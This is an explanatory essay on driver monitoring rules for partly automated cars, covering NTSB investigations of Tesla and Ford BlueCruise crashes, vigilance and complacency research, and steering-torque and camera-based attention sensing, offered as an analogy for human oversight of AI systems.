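# Driver monitoring rules for partly automated cars as a model for human oversight of AI

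## What a partly automated car asks of its driver, and why attention lapses

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. Examples of such systems include Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Because people are bad at this kind of watching, many of these cars also have a driver monitoring system, which estimates whether the driver is attentive, usually from gaze, head position or force on the steering wheel. Driver monitoring rules specify what this system must detect and how the car must respond.

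The rules vary widely in force. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, can only make recommendations. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, awards points. The European Union's General Safety Regulation binds carmakers but covers all driving, automated or not, while UN Regulation No. 171 deals specifically with driver assistance. All of them are relevant to the newer problem of keeping people attentive when they supervise AI systems, because that job also consists largely of watching a machine that usually works.

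### Level 2 automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. One example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a set distance behind the car ahead. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed at once. A Level 3 system also monitors the road under limited conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its limited conditions, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere. The main change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3, because up to Level 2 the driver must still monitor the road.

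The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) uses SAE's definition of Level 2 automation, in which the system steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver does everything else, which means watching the surroundings, detecting and responding to hazards, noticing when the automation has failed, and taking over. Drivers of "hands-free" versions have the same duties, even though they can take their hands off the wheel.

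The NTSB examined Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E after two fatal crashes. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, so the driver has to. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars, and braking hard for an overpass is dangerous too. The owner's manual warns in general terms that the system does not avoid crashes, but it does not mention this limit. A driver may therefore follow moving traffic for months, see the car brake correctly each time, and have no way of learning from experience that it may not brake for a stopped car at 70 mph.

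Someone who steers by hand has to watch the road because the car otherwise drifts within seconds, and the drift makes them look up again. With Level 2 automation, a driver who looks down for four seconds finds the car still in the middle of its lane and gets no sign that looking down was a mistake.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the same operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is mostly monitoring and emergency takeover. People cannot monitor for long when little happens. Taking over requires skill and a current picture of the situation, and operators lose both when they are not controlling the process. Better automation makes this worse, she wrote, because an operator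 who intervenes once a year needs more preparation than one who intervenes every day. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where operators may have minutes to diagnose a fault. A driver often has only a few seconds, which makes taking over harder, although most people also still drive by hand and so lose less skill than a plant operator might.

### Vigilance decrement and automation complacency

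Bainbridge's claim about monitoring rests on work that began with wartime radar operators. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why they missed signals late in a watch. His 1948 paper, "The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search", describes an experiment in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, one each second. It took a double step twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals. Each participant sat alone for two hours and pressed a key on seeing a double step. Participants missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. Boredom and sustained effort were enough to cause it in the clock test, which involved no automation or phones.

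Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) looked for the same effect in a simulated partly automated car. Participants had to spot hazards that the car's automation would fail to detect. As the drive progressed, they spotted fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did spot. They also reported high workload and stress, which suggests that watching an automated car is tiring work.

People also check an automated system less because it has usually worked, which researchers call automation complacency. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) isolated this effect with a simple flight simulation. Twenty-four adults used one screen to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel by switching pumps, and supervise an automated routine that monitored four gauges. A gauge went out of range sixteen times every ten minutes. Normally the routine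 lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the routine failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press the right key.

The groups differed only in the pattern of the routine's reliability. For one group it was constant, at either 87.5 percent (14 of 16 faults caught) or 56.25 percent (9 of 16), and for the other it alternated between these two values every ten minutes. The experimenters told both groups beforehand that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed. In the first ten minutes the groups' detection rates did not differ reliably. In all eleven later blocks the group with varying reliability did significantly better, passing 80 percent detection after the fourth block, while the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the experimenters switched the routine off for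 the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

People who supervised a constant routine that missed 7 faults in 16 were as poor at catching the missed faults as people whose constant routine missed only 2. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected something like this, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a thing when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. On this account, people stop watching a consistent machine even when its performance is mediocre. The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations, since the two groups were equally good at the gauges by hand, equally fast, and equally good at the joystick and fuel tasks.

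The journal article that followed, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers 40 people in two experiments and reports that the difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. In a less often cited result, participants whose only task was supervising the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. Complacency in this setting therefore depended on participants having other tasks that competed for their attention while the automation seemed to be handling the gauges.

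A Level 2 system takes over the manual work that competed for attention in the simulator, so a driver who only watched might do well, at least until the vigilance decrement set in. But few drivers only watch. Most also use a navigation screen, check a phone or eat. The automation in the laboratory also failed two to seven times every ten minutes, whereas a driver on a familiar motorway may go weeks without a failure. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still harm performance when automation was at least 99 percent reliable, though they had not tested this.

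Training seems to be a weak remedy for lapses in attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### What drivers do on the road

Laboratory participants supervise an assigned task for an hour or two, while field studies use in-car cameras to record people as they drive. The NTSB cites several field studies as evidence that drivers in Level 2 mode look away from the road for longer and use devices more than when driving by hand. The findings are fairly consistent in direction, but the samples are small.

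For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (2019), which a Toyota research centre funded, Gaspar and Carney had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week along a busy interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. The NTSB cites this study and work by Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021) as evidence that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road both grow under Level 2 automation.

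Morando's group published two studies of Tesla drivers that year. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves to build a statistical model of where they had been looking. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* follows 16 owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, glances downward and to the centre console rose above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. A change that quick cannot be a vigilance decrement, which takes time to develop. The owners already knew their cars, and they more likely decided beforehand how closely they needed to supervise them.

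The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the longest of these trials. In Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for a month. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. The researchers later added two more groups, and Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reported on all 29 drivers. They measured the time each group spent on visual-manual activity, which meant using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, or reaching for things. The figures below are percentages of driving time on limited-access roads above 25 mph.

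| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and spent less time on other things under Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but their time on other things under Pilot Assist more than tripled in the second two weeks. Group C was busy with other things about a third of the time from the start.

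The best-known claim from this work is that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. It comes from a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), made after IIHS found coding errors in the first version of the data. In the 2024 analysis, however, which uses a later version of the same group's data, the odds ratio of 17.4 compares Pilot Assist with driving by hand in weeks 3 and 4. (The odds are the share of time with the behaviour divided by the share without it.) Compared with the group's own first two weeks with Pilot Assist, the ratio is 9.55. The 95 percent confidence interval around 17.4 is wide, from 3.44 to 87.9, because group A used Pilot Assist for only about one hour in total in weeks 3 and 4, with hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of that time, or roughly four minutes.

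Group B's rise is based on little more than half an hour of Pilot Assist use in weeks 3 and 4. Group C used the system for about 26 hours over the month, so its figures are the most reliable, and they show a high level of distraction that did not grow. The claim that drivers are more distracted under Level 2 therefore has better support than the popular claim that distraction increases as they get used to it. Even the first claim has a weakness, because the volunteers chose when to switch the system on. If they did so on easy stretches, the easier driving may explain some of the extra phone use.

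Group C also differed from the other groups in several ways. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, the training stressed the system's benefits, and the researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways. In the published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that long exposure to roads where the system works well may explain why this group turned to other activities so early.

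*This is your brain on autopilot* reports some contrary evidence from an on-road experiment in which 71 people drove four different cars, by hand and with partial automation, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Drivers new to the technology stayed mentally and visually engaged with the road. But each drive lasted only 20 minutes, and a newcomer in an experiment has good reason to pay attention. Groups A and B were also cautious in their first two weeks. We can't infer much from either result about how attentive owners are in their second year.

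### Drifting off and choosing to look away

A lapse is a period in which a person assigned to supervise a system is not supervising it. The NTSB distinguishes unintentional lapses, in which the mind wanders because too little happens to hold it, from intentional ones, such as when a driver texts or watches a video. Both can occur in the same person. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, recorded her own experience of driving a Tesla in a 2017 case study. She felt more aware of the surrounding traffic with Autopilot on, but over time she also noticed her mind wandering and her attention moving to texting or the navigation system.

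Unintentional and intentional lapses have different causes. Mackworth's participants were trying to see the double steps and missed them anyway, so telling them to try harder would not have addressed the cause. A driver who picks up a phone has usually judged that the car can manage for a moment, and the car's record so far supports that judgement. Field studies mostly count intentional lapses, because a camera can record a hand on a phone. A driver who faces the road but thinks about work looks attentive on video, so the percentages in the table probably understate how often nobody was supervising the car.

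Lapses of attention are predictable across many drivers, even though nobody can say when a particular driver will lose focus or reach for a phone. Nearly everyone's mind wanders when they watch something uneventful for a long time. Texting is a choice, but thousands of drivers face that choice on a dull road, with a phone within reach and a car that has not failed yet, and some steady fraction of them will choose the phone. Insurers rely on the same regularity when they price collisions that no driver plans to have.

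Suppose drivers are not supervising for a share *p* of the time, and the automation fails in ways that need a human *N* times a year across all cars on the road. If lapses and failures are independent, about *p* × *N* failures a year will happen while the driver is not watching. With *p* at one quarter, close to group B's figure in its last two weeks, that is one failure in four. Independence is a crude assumption, and the true share could be higher or lower. Drivers tend to look away when the road seems quiet, so the share would be lower if failures cluster in heavy traffic and higher if the typical failure is a stopped car on an otherwise empty motorway.

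Designers and regulators of such cars can therefore treat inattention as predictable, like the stopping distance of the brakes, and ask what the car should do about it. People who oversee AI systems have a similar task. They check the output or actions of a system that is mostly right, and they are supposed to step in when it is wrong. What can we learn from the rules for cars about keeping these people attentive, and where does the comparison fail?

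## Deciding whether to correct the driver or the car

If lapses are predictable, a safety body can try to reduce the harm by changing drivers' behavior, through instructions, traffic law and punishment, or by asking for changes to the car. The NTSB has faced this choice in six investigations of crashes in Level 2 mode, beginning with one in 2016. It named the driver's inattention or distraction in the probable cause of all six, but it sent most of its requests to carmakers and regulators.

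An NTSB report gives a probable cause, which is a short formal account of why the crash happened, often followed by contributing factors. In its numbered findings, the Board can also criticise something it has not shown to have caused the crash. Its recommendations go to whoever could prevent the next crash. The Board does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of evidence in damages suits. The Board can therefore name a driver's inattention as a cause and still ask the carmaker to act, because the carmaker may be better placed to prevent a repeat.

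### Four Tesla crashes

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was turning across the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had sensed his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The Board listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let him stop supervising for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. It recommended that the six carmakers then selling Level 2 cars stop drivers from using the automation outside the conditions it was designed for (H-17-41) and develop a better way of sensing whether the driver is engaged (H-17-42).

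In January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked in a freeway lane in Culver City, California, while its crew dealt with an earlier crash. Nobody was hurt. This time the Board included Autopilot's design in the cause, along with the driver's inattention and overreliance, because the design had permitted him to disengage from driving. The Board's recommendation H-17-42 already covered the problem.

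The March 2019 crash at Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one at Williston. A lorry crossed the road, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot went under its trailer, and the Tesla's driver died. The Board again cited the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. The contributing factors it listed included Autopilot's design and Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions. Another was that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had failed to develop a way to check that carmakers had such restrictions.

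Tesla had told the Board that limits of this kind do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. Both sides accept that a Level 2 driver must supervise, but they disagree about whether to correct the driver or the car. Tesla concluded that the driver should also choose the road, while the Board thought that people supervise badly, so the car should not leave every such choice to them.

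The investigation that went furthest towards blaming the car concerned a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the area between the freeway and an exit ramp and struck the end of a barrier. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, died. In its 2020 statement of probable cause, the Board listed Autopilot's steering first and the driver's lack of response second, and it named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The Board repeated recommendation H-17-42, added requests for a monitoring standard, and asked phone makers to lock distracting functions while a person is driving.

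### What became of the recommendations

As of March 2026, the NTSB still listed recommendation H-17-42 as open for all six carmakers. It rated five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable. Its 2026 report did not name the carmaker rated unacceptable, but in 2020 its chairman had complained that Tesla alone had not formally answered.

H-17-41 has had some effect on Ford, which never received it. Ford did not make Level 2 cars when the Board wrote to the six manufacturers, but it later restricted hands-free BlueCruise to highways it has mapped and approved, and the Board praised this. BlueCruise's other mode, which requires hands on the wheel, still works on most roads with clear lane markings.

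The three monitoring recommendations from Mountain View depended on one another. H-20-3 and H-20-7 asked NHTSA and SAE International, respectively, to work together on performance standards for driver monitoring systems, and H-20-4 asked NHTSA to make the standards mandatory once they existed. Six years later, there were still no standards. NHTSA told the Board in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, but that its own research was continuing and it had the expertise to write standards alone.

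The Board then closed all three. It marked H-20-3 and H-20-4 "Acceptable Action/Superseded", and H-20-7 "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". "Acceptable" refers to NHTSA's research effort, since NHTSA had produced neither a standard nor a rule. In the replacement, H-26-4, the Board asks NHTSA to require monitoring in all new Level 2 cars and sets out minimum requirements for it. The request no longer depends on NHTSA and SAE agreeing.

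That request is one of six new ones from the Ford investigation.

| Number | Sent to | What the Board asked for |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, including ways to keep drivers engaged and maximum speeds |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | A rule that Level 2 cars notify their maker of crashes it must report |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | A rule that Level 2 cars record the state of the automation, driver alerts and faults |
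| H-26-4 | NHTSA | A rule requiring monitoring that catches accumulated short glances, tells the road from a phone held in front of it, and alerts drivers soon enough |
| H-26-5 | Ford | The same monitoring improvements in its new cars |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Emergency braking that stays on during BlueCruise, and tighter limits on speeding |

None of the six recommendations calls for action by drivers, or by the people who train or license them. The NTSB (2026) sent the recommendations in letters dated 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days, by 13 July. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, but not Ford, to reply in that time, though the Secretary may refuse the request.

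The Board had marked H-26-3 "Open—Unacceptable Response" from the start. It replaces requests for crash data that the Board had made after Williston, which the Department and NHTSA had not acted on to its satisfaction. NHTSA had planned a first step towards recording rules for Level 2 cars but dropped it in 2025. The Board marked H-26-4 "Open—Await Response", a more hopeful label that reflects NHTSA's research on monitoring.

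### San Antonio and Philadelphia

The two Ford crashes happened eight days apart in 2024. Both involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise, at night and at over 70 mph. Each car hit a stationary vehicle, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a man driving a Ford on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The man had been following directions on his car's central screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit. The NTSB calculated that the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of nearly 75 mph. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Shortly before the crash, a woman driving a Chevrolet by hand had come upon the Honda and moved quickly into the next lane.

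The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." His car had warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for about one second in total.

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford driven by a 23-year-old woman hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing the other two drivers. The Board estimated the woman's blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; Pennsylvania's limit is 0.08. Tests also found cannabis. A photograph taken by the Ford's monitoring camera two seconds before impact showed her facing forward and holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

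A sighting distance of 524 feet gave her about five seconds at 71 mph and would have given her 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles and the investigators could not tell when it moved out of her way. They concluded that an attentive driver at the legal speed would probably have had time to react. This is a weaker claim than they made about San Antonio, where the view was long and clear.

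### What the Board attributes to design

The NTSB's probable cause for each crash begins with the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, the NTSB found that overreliance on BlueCruise had led to distraction, likely by the navigation system. In Philadelphia, it cited alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, along with distraction, likely by a phone, and overreliance on and misuse of the system.

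The Board then listed the car's design as a contributing factor. For San Antonio, it said that the Ford's automation, including its emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stopped Honda. For Philadelphia, it cited Ford's poor integration of its speed control with BlueCruise, which let the car go through a work zone far above the speed limit.

The Board criticised driver monitoring in its findings but mentioned it in neither statement. Ford's system restarted its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road, did not add up repeated glances away, and could not tell the road from a phone held in the line of sight. After the Mountain View crash, by contrast, the Board had listed Tesla's monitoring as a contributing factor.

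The Board did not explain the difference, but there are some likely reasons. It acknowledged that Ford's camera was an improvement on systems that only sense force on the steering wheel. In San Antonio the car had warned the driver twice in the final half minute, so it is hard to show that a better system would have saved the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia nobody could examine the woman's phone, and the Board found only that the system's limits "would have permitted" her to use it without an alert.

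The 2026 report is therefore more cautious than its recommendations suggest. It shows that the monitoring was weak and that two inattentive drivers got past it. We can only infer whether stronger monitoring would have prevented either crash.

The NTSB (2026) was blunter in its news release, where it put "automation overreliance" in the headline and described the monitoring as ineffective at detecting distraction or disengagement. The chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, directed her remarks at manufacturers and regulators. "Overreliance" fits both readings of the crashes, because relying on the car is something the driver does, but a driver only comes to rely on a car that has behaved reliably for a long time.

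### Whether drivers who knew better would have done better

Correcting the driver might make sense if these people did not understand their cars. A clearer manual or a better demonstration at the dealership might then be enough.

The NTSB, however, wrote that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the two Ford crashes or in any of its earlier Level 2 investigations. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and he showed in conversation with Ford that he knew how BlueCruise worked. The Board concluded from this that directives and warnings have limited effect, and that a car that keeps its driver involved is a stronger remedy.

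The evidence for this is weaker than the Board's wording suggests. The Philadelphia car belonged to someone with the same surname as the driver, and investigators could not determine how much the driver had used it. The formal findings are more careful and rule out inexperience as a factor only in San Antonio. The Board did argue that the way the Philadelphia driver held the phone, apparently to avoid alerts, suggests she relied on the system. It may also mean she knew how the camera worked, but one photograph is not enough to establish that.

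A driver can also be familiar with a system in general without knowing a particular limit, such as the one on stopped cars above 65 mph, which Ford's manual leaves out. Ford also told the investigators that it would not expect emergency braking of that generation to recognise a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. There is no evidence that the San Antonio driver knew either fact. He knew he had to watch the road, which should have been enough, but a driver told plainly that "this car may not stop for a stationary vehicle" might have watched it more closely.

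A study the Board cites also supports this. Mueller and colleagues (2025) had people drive a Level 2 car that required hands on the wheel, and on average the drivers received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles. We can't tell from this figure how often they would have let go without the instruction, so it shows that rules alone leave many lapses, but not that rules are useless.

### The argument for correcting the car

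The Board never sets out its reasoning as a single argument, but its reports support one like this:

1. A Level 2 system will sometimes fail to respond to a hazard.
2. When it does, only an attentive driver can prevent the crash.
3. At any moment some drivers are not attending, including some who know they should.
4. Instructions and warnings in a manual do not change this enough.
5. The design of the car affects how often drivers lapse and how much harm follows.
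6. Carmakers can change the design of every new car, and regulators can make them do it.

Therefore, anyone who wants fewer of these crashes should change the car.

The claims that the system will fail and that the driver is the backup are close to true by definition. SAE's standard describes Level 2 as capable of only limited detection and response. Decades of research on vigilance and complacency support the claim that drivers' attention lapses, and the San Antonio driver illustrates it well.

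The argument depends mostly on the claim about design. The NTSB cites a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who felt comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one manufacturer to 52 percent for another. Differences between the cars presumably explain some of this gap, but advertising and differences between the people who buy each brand may also contribute.

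Even if design matters a great deal, a particular change may not help. The San Antonio driver looked up after both alerts, then went back to the screen. He might have done the same if the system had warned him sooner. So the argument supports changing the car, but it doesn't show which changes would work.

A rule that made Level 2 systems more annoying might lead drivers to switch them off, which would lead to more deaths if the systems prevented many crashes. A 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and found no lower crash rate for the partly automated ones. This suggests that the main drawback of a stricter system is inconvenience. However, the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform differently.

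The conclusion is about prevention, and a driver can still be held fully responsible for what he did. Similarly, a town can put a barrier on a dangerous bend and still prosecute people who speed around it.

### The case for the driver's responsibility

The best evidence for correcting the driver comes from the other drivers on the road. In San Antonio, the woman in the Chevrolet avoided the Honda without any automation. The Ford driver was on the same road and had a long view and two warnings, and the NTSB concluded that he had an adequate opportunity to see the hazard and begin to avoid it.

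The Philadelphia crash is a stronger example. The driver was drunk, probably using a phone, and 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. All three are dangerous even in a car with no automation, and she could have avoided each by deciding differently before the emergency began. The Board found that if she had been driving at 45 mph, the Ford's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert her sooner or reduce the force of the impact.

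Ford took this position publicly. *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (CarPro, 2026), an article on a consumer car site, includes a company statement thanking the Board for an investigation that "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents", promised to seriously consider the recommendations, and described BlueCruise as comparable to many other carmakers' systems.

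The part about defects is true in the narrow sense that the NTSB found no mechanical fault in either car that predated the crash. BlueCruise worked as Ford had designed it, and the Board objects to the design. Its findings list "implementation deficiencies", such as letting drivers set a cruising speed 20 mph above the limit and allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced limits. NHTSA decides whether a design is legally a safety defect, and it still had investigations into BlueCruise open in April 2026, according to CarPro.

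Ford's statement is misleading about alcohol, because a reader would reasonably conclude that two drunk people had been using BlueCruise. In San Antonio, the drunk person was the man in the stopped Honda. The Board expressly ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver as a factor, and wrote only that the Honda driver's impairment may have been why he had stopped there.

Even when a driver is drunk and clearly at fault, the driver is not necessarily the right one to correct. Alcohol-impaired driving is illegal everywhere in the United States and heavily punished, yet 12,429 people died in crashes involving it in 2023. The Board has asked for stronger drink-driving laws, but its 2026 report also repeated recommendation H-22-22, which asks NHTSA to require all new cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. Congress had already ordered a rule on such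 technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

The driver was not solely responsible for the speeding either. She chose the speed, but the car kept driving hands-free at 72 mph past 45 mph signs. Ford's speed-limiting feature was evidently off, because even its most permissive setting would have held her to 65. If the car had required the feature and allowed a smaller margin over the limit, she would still have been drunk and distracted, but the car would have been going much slower.

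### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued that people like these drivers can take too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated technology. When the system fails, the nearest person is held responsible, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. In both, much of the blame went to operators who were struggling with confusing information from their equipment.

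A crash fits the idea only if the person had little real control and the blame shifted to them from others who had more.

The Philadelphia driver is a poor example of a crumple zone. She could have stayed sober, slowed down or put away her phone, and nothing in the car made any of these difficult. Ford's design gave her more opportunity to do harm, but if the term covered her, it would cover anyone who misuses a machine.

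The San Antonio crash is harder to judge. The driver formally had complete control, since he could brake or steer at any moment, and he had far more time than a pilot in a sudden emergency. His practical control was weaker because the car had been holding its lane and speed without his help, and its monitoring system classed him as attentive in the last five seconds. But he'd had two warnings, and he could have seen what he needed to through the windscreen. Elish's operators looked at their instruments and were misled, whereas he mostly failed to look. Elish's concept captures part of his situation, because Ford had given him a job that people do badly and a monitor that classed him as attentive.

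The shifting of blame is easier to see in the aftermath of the crashes than in the Board's report. The Board named Ford's design in both probable causes and sent none of its new requests to drivers. Ford's statement blamed drivers instead, and the drunk driver in Philadelphia influenced its account of the San Antonio crash. This was most harmful to the Honda's driver, who had no part in supervising the automation and could not respond.

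Drivers are also more likely to be blamed because evidence about them is easier to get. Police can smell alcohol at the roadside, ask a driver what happened and request phone records. But only Ford could read the modules that recorded what its automation was doing, and for one of them it needed a special tool from its supplier. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help neither it nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the investigators called.

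In an ordinary crash, with no federal investigators, the file would probably record that the driver was distracted and include nothing about the car. H-26-3, the request for mandatory recording, would help correct this. It would also protect carmakers when the automation was off or had worked well, so it doesn't require deciding in advance who was to blame.

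## Choosing a sign of attention to measure

No sensor can measure attention directly, so every driver monitoring system infers it from a sign it can measure, such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of the eyes. The system may therefore fail to warn an inattentive driver who shows the sign, or may needlessly warn an attentive driver who doesn't.

### Force on the steering wheel

Cars with electric power steering already have a sensor that measures torque, or how hard the driver is turning the wheel, so carmakers can use it to check for hands on the wheel at little extra cost. A driver who holds the wheel while the car steers produces small torques without meaning to. The system treats these torques as evidence that a hand is on the wheel, and the hand as evidence that the driver is supervising.

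According to the NTSB's 2017 report on the Williston crash, the weight of the hands on the wheel was enough to register as driver interaction on that Tesla. A driver who has dozed off with one hand hanging from the side of the wheel may therefore produce the same signal as one who is ready to steer, and so may an object. A half-kilogram weight on the side of the rim, 18 centimetres from the centre, produces a torque of up to 0.9 newton metres for as long as it stays there. The trick is common enough that IIHS now tries it when it rates these systems.

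The sensor can also miss a hand that is on the wheel. A hand at the top of the wheel presses towards the centre and produces almost no torque, and if two hands pull down equally on either side, their torques cancel out. This may explain some of the complaints from Tesla drivers in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One said that when they rested a hand on the wheel, the car "will say my hand is not there".

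The Williston driver's record shows that torque on the steering wheel is a weak measure of attention. The car detected torque on seven occasions, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of his time on Autopilot. It also displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The matching counts suggest, but don't prove, that he mostly touched the wheel to clear the message and then let go. He never let the warnings reach the second, louder chime. The longest period between alerts in which the car didn't detect his hands was nearly six minutes.

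In one sense the sensor worked, because we would expect so little torque from someone who was hardly involved. But Tesla's software counted each brief touch as supervision and let the next hands-off stretch begin. The low figure doesn't prove inattention either, since he could have watched the road with his hands in his lap. The better evidence is that he had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and neither braked nor steered. The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate means" of judging engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

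### Touch

Some cars sense contact with the steering wheel instead of force, using a conductive layer in the rim whose electrical properties change when a hand touches it. This sensor can detect the light or balanced grip that a torque sensor misses, and a plain weight is less likely to pass for a hand. It probably misses some hands too. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which sets out how the programme scores monitoring and dashboard controls, lists cold, dry or calloused fingers and non-conductive gloves as reasons a touch control may not respond. A steering wheel that works on a similar principle may have trouble with the same hands.

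Even a perfect hand detector would establish only that the driver could take the wheel quickly. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the driver is paying attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. Carmakers that sell hands-free driving also don't rely on hands on the wheel as a sign of attention in that mode. Ford's BlueCruise requires torque on the wheel only when the driver switches on hands-free mode, and then relies on a camera.

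### Head position and gaze

The camera in the Mach-E sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Cameras of this kind usually work with infrared light, which lets them capture a face at night without dazzling the driver. Software finds the face in the picture and estimates which way the head is pointing. To estimate gaze as well, it typically locates the pupils and the infrared reflections on the eyes, and works out the direction from their relative positions.

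Head position is the easier of the two to measure, because a head is large and sunglasses don't hide it. When the NTSB wrote about Williston in 2017, it described Cadillac's new Super Cruise as using an infrared camera to track the driver's head. The inference that drivers attend to whatever their head is facing fails when their eyes move without the head. Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" looks, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" looks, in which the eyes move and the face stays forward. It adds a third type for drivers who lean over, such as towards the passenger footwell. A system that can follow the head but has lost track of the eyes cannot detect lizard looks, and Euro NCAP classes it as degraded.

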